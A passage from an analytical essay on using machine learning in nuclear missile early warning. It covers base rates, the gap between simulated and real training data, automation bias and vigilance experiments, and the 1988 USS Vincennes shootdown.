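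Engineers can correct for this if they know the proportion of launches in both settings. But the corrected figure is still only the probability of a launch. American satellites have detected thousands of real launches since 1970, including tests, space rockets and missiles fired in other countries' wars, and none was part of a nuclear attack. To judge whether a launch is part of an attack, officers need to know where the missile is heading and whether anyone has a reason to attack.

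Designers could build some of that knowledge into the software. The Defense Innovation Unit, for example, would include intelligence reports. This creates a new risk, because if intelligence about a crisis has already raised the score, a leader who then allows for the crisis will count it twice and overestimate the danger.

The false-track filter is also weaker evidence than it may seem from the 80 percent of false tracks it removes. If it keeps every real track and a fifth of the false ones, passing the filter has a likelihood ratio of 5, and false tracks would still outnumber real ones by 240 to 1. The filter would save operators a great deal of work, but a ratio of 5 is far below the further 270,000 that leaders would need to justify a launch after a threat assessment conference in calm conditions.

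### Learning from simulations

Engineers who want examples of an attack have to use missile tests, exercises and simulations. Simulated data is quick to produce. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a simulator that can produce 21,600 radar images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. But according to the same paper, models trained on simulated images often do poorly on real ones, because the two differ in ways the simulator's designers did not capture.

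Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues at US Navy and Air Force laboratories measured how large this gap can be in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). They trained classifiers to recognize ten kinds of military vehicle from simulated radar images, then tested them on real images of the same vehicles. Although the simulations had been carefully matched to the real images, the classifiers averaged only 11 to 26 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

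Adding heavy random noise to the training images closed much of the gap, raising accuracy to between 73 and 92 percent, presumably because it stopped the classifiers from relying on details of the background. But Rainey and colleagues chose the amount of noise by trying different levels and checking the results on real images. Engineers can do the same for a missile test but not for a nuclear attack, so they would not know whether their model's accuracy in an attack would be closer to 11 percent or to 92 percent.

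The range from 73 to 92 percent comes from 50 classifiers with the same design and training data, which differed only in the random numbers they started with. A warning center that installed one of them would need real data to find out whether that one was good.

### Unfamiliar signals

An obvious safeguard is to have the software flag any signal that is unlike its training data, so that people know to distrust the score. Rainey and colleagues also tested this, using a method that measured how far each new image was from the training images in the classifier's internal representation. It worked well on inputs that were completely out of place, flagging every photograph of an everyday object and every image of pure noise.

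Flagging was a poor guide to errors on more plausible images. Four of the classifiers flagged 48 to 92 percent of the original simulated images, which had no added noise, yet classified most of them correctly. They made more mistakes on the real images but flagged only 16 to 32 percent of them. An officer who relied on the flags would often have doubted correct classifications.

The classifier's confidence may not help either. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, explain that neural networks tend to be overconfident about radar targets they have never seen, so their outputs for known and unknown objects can look the same. The remedies they study include training a classifier on some objects it should learn to reject and combining the outputs of 25 separately trained models. Both are sensible, but all 25 models learn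 from the same data. If that data leaves out a certain kind of rocket, the models' agreement about it does not amount to 25 independent pieces of evidence.

Infrared detectors have similar problems. *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) describes the detection of small, distant objects as highly sensitive to sensor type and viewing conditions. The Space Force is preparing to field a new missile-warning architecture, as Albon notes. A launch and its background will look different from low orbit, so a model trained on older data may need retraining before anyone can rely on it.

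Newer methods handle unfamiliar types of data better. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) reports a method that avoided more than half of the false alarms in a comparison on such data. The method also found targets hidden in clutter that other methods almost completely missed. Researchers could measure this improvement because the unfamiliar data contained real targets.

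### Scores for events that almost never happen

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, engineers collect all signals that scored about 0.9, for example, and see whether about 90 percent were launches. This works for common events, but there are no cases of nuclear attack to count, and very high scores are hard to check even for ordinary launches.

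To show with 95 percent confidence that a classifier mistakes a harmless signal for an attack less than once in 270,000 times, engineers would need to test it on about 810,000 harmless signals without a mistake. At 6,500 potential events a month, collecting that many would take more than ten years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the signals are independent, whereas a thousand tracks from the same bank of sunlit clouds would test the classifier on only one kind of problem.

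The same arithmetic applies to the claim that the false-track filter kept every real event. If the trial had the usual 1,200 false tracks for each real one, its 100,000 tracks would have included only about 83 real events. A filter that wrongly discards 3.5 percent of real events would still have about a 5 percent chance of keeping all 83. The number of real events may have been higher, since the designers could have added launches to the sample, but the Space Force did not give it in its announcement.

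Losing 3.5 percent of tracks would hardly matter in a massive attack if the errors were independent, because the filter would still keep the tracks of about 96 of every 100 missiles. But if the errors shared a cause, such as an unfamiliar type of missile, the filter could discard every track. Pairs of sensors have the same common-cause problem.

Satellites that look for wildfires face a milder version of the problem, because fires are rare but real examples exist. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) tests its models on the full range of data, in which burning pixels are extremely scarce, instead of on a sample selected to contain enough fires. This matters because a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of fire-free pixels seems excellent, but it would produce 1,000 false detections in an image with a million such pixels. Buyers of missile warning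 software should ask for tests on similarly complete data.

### Deliberate deception

These error rates apply only when nobody is trying to fool the system. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, warns that machine learning is particularly vulnerable to attacks that make a model misjudge a threat. Its paper is mainly about military AI outside nuclear systems and reports no test on warning software, but the concern applies to any classifier whose weaknesses an opponent could discover.

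Deception makes peacetime statistics much less useful. A false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 measures how often clouds, fires and faulty parts happen to resemble a launch, not how often a signal designed to resemble one would succeed. An enemy might also want the software to dismiss real missiles as harmless. A second kind of sensor helps in both cases, because the enemy would have to manipulate two different physical measurements at once.

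### Errors that look like correct answers

Operators could recognize the chip failure of June 1980 because it produced random missile counts that differed between command posts. A classifier that misjudges a signal produces a normal-looking score. If every command post runs the same model on the same data, they will all get the same wrong score, and running the model again won't change it. The false alarm of 1983, when Soviet software reported sunlight as missile launches with high confidence, is a closer parallel to this kind of error.

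Lin goes further, arguing that in the November 1979 alarm, an AI responsible for combining all the early-warning data "would almost certainly" have taken the exercise scenario for a real attack, because a realistic exercise reproduces what the sensors would show during one. Someone would have had to look beyond the sensor data to see that the alarm was false.

This is true of an AI that received only the exercise data. But the actual sensors showed no attack, which is how officers found the error. An AI connected directly to the satellites and radars could have found the same contradiction, perhaps in seconds. Whether it failed would have depended on where the false data entered the system and whether its designers had given it a way to compare sources.

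Training such an AI could make the problem worse. Engineers have no real attacks to train it on, so they would probably use exercise scenarios as examples of an attack. The classifier might then give its highest scores to stray exercise data, because nothing else would resemble its training examples so closely.

### AI as a check on false alarms

Human officers have never seen a nuclear attack either. They get tired, they can watch only so many screens, and in 1979 and 1980 they had to make sense of contradictory displays within minutes. Software that removes obviously false tracks would leave them more time for the few that matter. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that if governments use AI well, it could reduce the risk of nuclear war, partly by improving early warning.

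Agahi describes two other ways AI could help. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and it could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a fault. Both would give officers a reason to doubt a false alarm before it reached a president.

Fault detection seems the more promising of the two. Engineers can collect many examples of faulty sensors, or create them by breaking equipment on purpose, and later check whether the software was right. Simple checks like those NORAD added after June 1980 can catch corrupted messages without AI. Machine learning would be more useful for slower, subtler faults, such as a detector that gradually becomes too sensitive in one part of its view.

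Comparing a signal's signature with those of past launches works well if the collection includes something similar. It could help officers recognize a routine test within seconds. It would have helped less in 1983, when the Soviet system was still new. The comparison can also mislead if the software must choose the closest match, so the software should be able to report that nothing matches well.

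In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019), nuclear policy specialist Jaganath Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would support restraint by looking for evidence that an alert is false. He suggests training it on past false alerts. He thinks AI can add only a little speed and accuracy to an already advanced warning system, and that it is more important to help people resist the pressure to believe an alarm.

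The training data is a serious problem for using machine learning to judge whether an alert is real. Every past alert of a nuclear missile attack was false, so a program that always answered "false alarm" would be right about all of them but would miss a real attack. The serious false alarms were few and had different causes, so a program that learned to recognize them might not recognize the next one.

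A more modest version could avoid this by searching for specific innocent explanations and showing officers what it found. It might report that the sun is directly behind the clouds where the launches appeared, that a known satellite is passing through the radar's beam, or that another country gave notice of a rocket launch from the same place. Officers could then check each explanation. This might have helped with the false alarms caused by the moon in 1960 and, if someone had entered the launch notice, by the Norwegian rocket in 1995. If the software found nothing, that would be only weak evidence of an attack, since the right explanation might not be among those it searches for.

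Lin's tests for lower-risk uses of AI help separate these proposals. He considers an application safer if mistakes have small consequences, people have time to review the results, they can check the results against the truth, and the rest of the system can work without the AI. Using AI to look for faulty sensors passes most of these tests. The false-track filter does fairly well, since officers usually learn soon enough whether a track was a real missile, and the Space Force planned to add the filter without disrupting its existing software. But if the filter discards a real missile's track, operators may never see the mistake. Keeping discarded tracks on a secondary display and regularly checking a sample of them would reduce that danger.

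Software that combines everything into one judgment about whether an attack is under way fails nearly all of Lin's tests. Nobody can check it against a real attack, the consequences of an error are enormous, and there is little time for review.

People are also still better at some of this work. *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile from DVIDS, the US military's news service, says one operator beat an automated system in speed and accuracy "100% of the time" at an important part of her job. The profile is meant to be flattering and doesn't describe the task, so it proves little about automation in general. But it suggests that the military should compare new software with its best operators as well as with its old software.

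### Predictions before a launch

Some systems are designed to warn of an attack before any missile is launched. This is the weakest kind of early detection, because there is no launch to detect. Satellite images may show crews fueling a rocket, but crews would do the same before a test, so the warning also depends on guessing what a government intends to do.

SIPRI considers AI less useful for judging intent than for predicting where a ballistic missile will land. A missile follows physical laws, but intentions are much harder to infer from the available data. SIPRI compares predicting the landing point to a puzzle, which more data can help solve, and judging intent to a mystery. Lin also considers judging intent a poor use for AI, because there is no clear truth to check the answers against. Even after a crisis ends peacefully, it can be impossible to know how close the other side came to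 attacking.

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union's foreign intelligence service, part of the KGB, ran a program called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing to strike first, such as blood drives or lights on late in government offices. According to a 1990 American review of the Soviet war scare, the KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 weighted factors. The model set American power at 100, and its designers thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike if it scored 60 or above. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

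The score did not measure whether the United States was going to attack, since a country can become relatively weaker for years without anyone planning to attack it. The designers had no record of past nuclear attacks against which to test the figure of 60, so it was only an opinion. The reports from abroad were also unreliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later recalled that his colleagues reported alarming signs they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. More data of this kind would have increased the model's confidence but not its accuracy.

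Even correct observations can support the wrong conclusion. Sankaran quotes the same review on NATO's exercise Able Archer in November 1983, when parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. An American general, Leonard Perroots, recommended against raising American readiness in response, which the review called "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". A program that monitored preparations for war could have correctly detected the Soviet moves and reported a higher chance of attack, even though a country that fears an attack makes many of the same preparations as a country planning one.

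The United States is now looking for better predictions. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its new software to uncover "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts would miss, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Wants AI System to Understand and Predict Space Threats* describes prediction as a main purpose of the project. A January 2025 presidential order on missile defense also called for ways to defeat missile attacks before launch. Modern software can process far more data than the KGB could, and it may become good at spotting physical preparations such as missile units leaving their bases. But it still has no examples of a nuclear attack from which to learn what usually follows such preparations.

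Bayes' rule shows that such a prediction can justify little. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, and a certain pattern of activity is ten times as likely before an attack as at other times, which would make it a remarkably good indicator. When the pattern appears, the chance of an attack on a given day rises from 1 in 365,000 to about 1 in 36,500. That is still too low to justify starting bomber engines in the earlier example, but the increase is a good reason to point more sensors at the area or to telephone the other government and ask what is going on.

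## Do people trust automated warnings too much or too little?

Officers can prevent harm from a false detection by checking it, but they may also ignore a correct one. Automation bias is following automated advice more than its reliability warrants. It leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems because the machine gave no alert (errors of omission). The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice that is good enough to follow.

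People who disagree with a machine may have good reasons rather than an aversion to it. An officer who doubts an unconfirmed alert in a calm week is applying Bayes' rule correctly, since nearly all such alerts are false. To tell bias from good judgment, researchers have to know how reliable the advice is and what else the person could have checked. They can control both in a laboratory, so most of the evidence comes from simulated cockpits, medical images and computer tasks.

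### Students in a simulated cockpit

Later research builds on an experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report on the work for NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simple simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, press a button as they passed points on a map, and press other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half had a computer aid that told them when to act. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always right.

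The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

The group with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses to the other group's 84. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about six fewer on the rest. That net gain would justify using the aid in many jobs, but a warning center can't judge an aid by its average score, because one wrong response could matter more than all the others together.

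On average, the students guessed that the computer announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed it when it was wrong, so their mistakes came more from failing to look at the gauges than from what they believed about the computer.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports on simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that there were five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Officers may likewise sincerely support dual phenomenology, the rule that requires a second source, and still act on the first.

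Their memories may not reveal the mistake either. In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An investigator asking officers whether a second sensor had confirmed a false alarm would need to check their answers against the recorded data.

Wrong automated suggestions also mislead doctors, though very experienced ones less often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy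 fell from 80 to 20 percent.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both forms of the bias. Correct software alerts reduced prescribing errors by 59 percent, and incorrect advice increased them by 87 percent. When the software failed to alert them, participants missed 29 percent more errors than people who had no software.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Few experiments have used a military task. Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. Participants learned to recognize the aircraft from the shape of the wings and tail, and practiced on five pictures with feedback.

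Participants then completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In eight of the nine conditions, they received advice after their first answer and could then change that answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, either extensively tested or still in testing, and either right or wrong. In the ninth condition, they received no advice and their first answer was final.

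Participants who knew least about AI and had used it least changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be right, but these rates include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure who takes AI advice too often.

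Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

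| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Got correct advice and did not change their answer, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows describe the same mistakes. Cadets made 20 of them in 516 rounds and civilians made 143 in 1,592. In about half of those rounds the AI gave correct advice, so nobody could make this mistake. The second row leaves those rounds out, which roughly doubles both rates, and adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. It is therefore the better guide to what happens when a machine is wrong.

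The figures don't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion, their term for the third row, than to automation bias. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, 45 percent of all rounds is about 90 percent of the rounds with correct advice. So the count apparently includes everyone who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right. It doesn't show how often people rejected good advice, or whether cadets did so as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

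Aversion to automation can be dangerous. By one account, the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had rejected a correct identification by their combat system.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing. Military training may explain it, but this comparison can't prove that. The civilians averaged only 52 percent in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, while the cadets averaged 77 percent, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The difference in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

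Cadets changed their answer more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 and 6.1 percent). These rates must use a narrower definition than the paper's summary table, which puts the cadets' overall rate at 14 percent.

It makes sense to give more weight to a system described as well tested if the description is true. In this experiment the description had no bearing on accuracy, because the experimenters decided at random whether each adviser was right. Officers who base their trust on claims about testing will trust a system too much or too little when those claims are inaccurate.

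### Why people check accurate systems less

A more accurate machine can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who check a very accurate system almost never find an error, so checking starts to seem like wasted effort.

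In a hypothetical warning system, one report in 100 is false, and officers catch nine out of ten false reports. One report in 1,000 is therefore a false one that gets through. Engineers then improve the system until only one report in 1,000 is false, but the officers have grown used to trusting it and now catch only one false report in ten. Nine reports in 10,000 are now false ones that get through, so a tenfold cut in the software's false reports has reduced the number that get past the officers by only 10 percent. The accuracy of software alone is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a warning center that uses it.

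The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favorable view of AI. A warning display that puts the raw sensor data several clicks away from the score may therefore discourage operators from checking the score against the data.

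People may also misjudge how much the machine adds to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats AI advice as independent evidence even when it partly relies on information the person already has. If the overlap is small, the advice always helps, but a sufficiently accurate AI does better alone than the person does with its help. This is a mathematical result, not a measurement of real people. An officer could make the same mistake by deciding that a satellite image looks like a launch and then treating a high score calculated from that image as independent confirmation.

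### Quiet watches and rare targets

Psychologists began studying long watches because radar operators in the Second World War became less reliable as their shifts went on. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, people watched for brief, infrequent signals for two hours. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that the decline in performance was most pronounced after the first half hour, and that later researchers found it could start within five minutes on some tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the decades of research that followed. The decline is one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) reports that researchers still can't agree on why it happens.

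Modern missile warning crews are in a somewhat different position, because computers alert them to possible launches and they see real missiles on most shifts. They never see an attack, so experiments on rare targets may be more relevant. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage screening task in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when only 1 percent of bags contained a target as when half did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

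*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but they did not reliably become worse at telling targets from other objects. Some of this caution is reasonable, since Bayes' rule also requires more evidence for something rare, but it can be a mistake when a miss would have very serious consequences.

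Immediate feedback after each decision strengthened the effect, probably because it kept reminding people that there was usually nothing there. Warning officers learn much the same thing from repeated false alerts. But we can't tell from the laboratory results how large the effect would be for nuclear warning. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1 in 100, and Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect.

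People may miss rare signals more because their minds wander than because they are cautious about reporting them. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare. If that is right, shorter watches would help more than reminders to report doubtful signals. But the participants did 1,420 nearly identical searches at home for £12, and a supervised military crew might stay more alert.

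### After many false alarms

The false alarms that come with a low alarm threshold can also reduce people's trust, slow their reactions to later alarms and make them less likely to respond at all, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Hospitals provide evidence from real work. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Staff who received too many false alerts began to ignore alerts, including some that might have been genuine, and in some hospitals they switched alarms off.

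The effect is not universal. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers ignored warning sounds whether or not the system was fairly reliable, and it cites other studies in which drivers responded about equally often despite different false alarm rates. People seem to vary in how much they adjust to false alarms, and a false alarm that has no consequences for a driver may have less effect than one that interrupts a nurse for the tenth time in a shift.

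People who stop trusting a system's alarms may still trust its silence. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* explains that researchers use "reliance" to mean the tendency to take the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. An officer could dismiss most alerts as false, which is too little trust, and still trust the system too much by assuming that no attack is under way whenever it is silent.

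People can dismiss a correct detection, as they did at Pearl Harbor. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two privates saw on radar what looked like more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away. One of them tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the aircraft to headquarters, where someone told them these were friendly bombers. A War on the Rocks article uses the case to argue that today's nuclear watch officers are also inclined to look for harmless explanations, and that many don't believe a surprise attack is possible. An enemy could encourage this tendency by causing false alarms before a real attack. The article bases its claims about what officers believe partly on one author's service in nuclear command aircraft, and gives no survey data.

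### What experiments can't show about officers and presidents

Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification because junior military personnel, unlike White House officials, do this kind of work. Their results may be somewhat relevant to an operator who decides whether a track is a missile, but they are much less relevant to a president, who doesn't see the track or its score. The president hears an officer's assessment and may not know how much of it came from software. Any excess trust on the president's part would be in the officer or the procedure.

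Participants also had nothing at stake, and the AI gave wrong advice about half the time. A night watch officer knows that a mistake could be catastrophic and works with a system that is usually right about launches but has never correctly reported an attack. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research suggesting that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. Higher stakes might make officers more skeptical than the students in Skitka's simulator, but fatigue and fear of missing an attack could have the opposite effect. The aircraft experiments did not test errors of omission, because participants never had to notice anything without a prompt.

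Real alarms are better evidence in some ways. American officers in 1979 and 1980 doubted the false data within minutes, and Petrov doubted a warning that his system reported with high confidence. But very few such cases exist, and in the American ones, working sensors contradicted the displays.

Orders can also produce the same behavior as automation bias. Under Strategic Air Command's rules before June 1980, even a perfectly calibrated duty officer would have alerted the bombers. Kahn and colleagues note more generally that procedures can require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, and training individuals won't correct that.

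### Attempts to improve calibration

In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs and tested several ways to reduce their errors. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did telling students to verify every message from the computer or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the computer had failed to report.

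The result for pairs matters because warning centers rely on several people looking at the same information. A second officer may add little if both are waiting for the same computer to alert them. Making people accountable for their performance is not a simple solution either. In their study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

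Having people make their own judgment first looks more promising. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* cites an experiment in which people searching mammograms made fewer errors if the software's marks appeared only after they had examined the image themselves. Its own results suggest that telling readers the software is fallible also helps. But participants in the aircraft experiments also answered before they saw any advice, and civilians still switched to the wrong answer in 18 percent of the rounds where the AI was wrong. A warning officer could record a first judgment in a few seconds, which would preserve an opinion that the score had not influenced.

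Showing uncertainty can help preserve trust after false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of volcano warnings, notes that people lose faith fastest when they read alerts as yes-or-no predictions and those predictions keep failing. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. A missile alert that gave a 1 in 2,700 chance of attack would not have been proved wrong when no attack came. But the number has to be well founded, and any explanation given with it needs care. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

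People can also practice giving probabilities themselves. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) asked people on a medical website to look for abnormal blood cells, which made up 20 percent of the images. Participants missed fewer abnormal cells when they gave probabilities and when the examples used for feedback contained a more even mix of normal and abnormal cells. Correcting the probabilities afterwards for known biases improved the results further. Warning officers could practice on ordinary launches, where they soon learn the answer, though doing well on these would not prove that their probabilities for attacks were well calibrated.

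Another method is to mix test targets in with the real work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added 50 test displays, each containing a target, to 250 ordinary ones in which targets were rare. People found more of the real targets, apparently because they expected them more often. The benefit depended on the test targets closely resembling the real ones. Many countries already require airport scanners to insert false images of weapons into the scans of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one are told immediately that it was a test.

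In missile warning, this would mean putting simulated attacks on live displays, which NORAD did by accident in November 1979. A center could confine the test to one operator's screen, but a single software fault might send it to other command posts. Even a safe test could only resemble the kind of attack its designers expected. An article in War on the Rocks recommends exercises without notice instead, because crews now usually know when a major exercise is coming and follow a scripted crisis that builds slowly. Exercises without notice would give officers practice at being surprised, but also one more harmless explanation for a real warning.

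## What happened when forces acted on a first reading?

No country has fired a nuclear weapon because of a false warning, but conventional forces have fired because of false warnings several times. Like nuclear warning crews, air-defense crews have to judge a track on a screen within minutes, but they don't need a president's permission to shoot. When they hit the wrong aircraft, investigators can often compare the recorded data with what the crew believed at the time.

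### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets by radar and controls the weapons used against them. In a popular account, Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The best source for checking that account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and his superiors' comments.

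The Vincennes was already in a gunfight with Iranian boats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Radar detected the Airbus 47 nautical miles away. Following standing instructions, the crew labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it flew out over the water.

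About three minutes later, a sailor saw a reading that led him to identify the aircraft as a fighter. It came from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. Civil aircraft reply in Mode III, and only military aircraft reply in Mode II. The sailor saw the Mode II code 1100, which intelligence reports had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. He was using a separate device that queried aircraft at a distance he had to set by hand, and he had left it set on the Bandar Abbas area. The atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

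There was plenty of evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14. Aegis recorded only a civil code, 6760, and showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge it. Crew members on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, thought it was a pilgrimage flight. They remembered telling an officer, who did not recall hearing it. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and nobody had detected a fighter's radar.

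In the last moments Rogers also heard that the aircraft was descending toward him. The sailor who kept reporting this had a console that showed it climbing. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without looking at his own console, and the large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude. Three others on watch supported the report, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they had not necessarily reached that conclusion independently.

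General George Crist, the head of Central Command, blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a story misperceive whatever contradicts it. The recorded data suggest that a confusing track number may have contributed. The ship first tracked the airliner as number 4474 and later as 4131. By then 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, and one operator called up that number for five seconds. The crew later gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380, so some of them may have seen the other aircraft's data. That would not explain why several of them remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Aegis recorded only after the missiles had hit.

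Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no electronic emissions from a fighter. He gave the order when the aircraft was about ten miles away. It had not answered repeated warnings, though many went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

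Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal and issued a letter of censure to the adviser. Crowe doubted that the report had been decisive, and the defense secretary withdrew the censure on his advice. These men were judging their own forces, and they also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

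The popular version is therefore half right. Aegis had the altitude, speed and civil code right, but it never identified the aircraft as an airliner. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised it as able to recognize aircraft types, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The F-14 label also began with a machine, which apparently picked up a real signal that the operator then attached to the wrong aircraft. The crew believed one brief reading from this secondary device over the continuous record from a better one.

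Crowe argued that even the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe had an interest in defending the decision, but if he was right, the default label did as much harm as the stray code. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, but Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". Under that rule, an airliner is likely to stay a suspect if its pilots don't realize a warning is meant for them.

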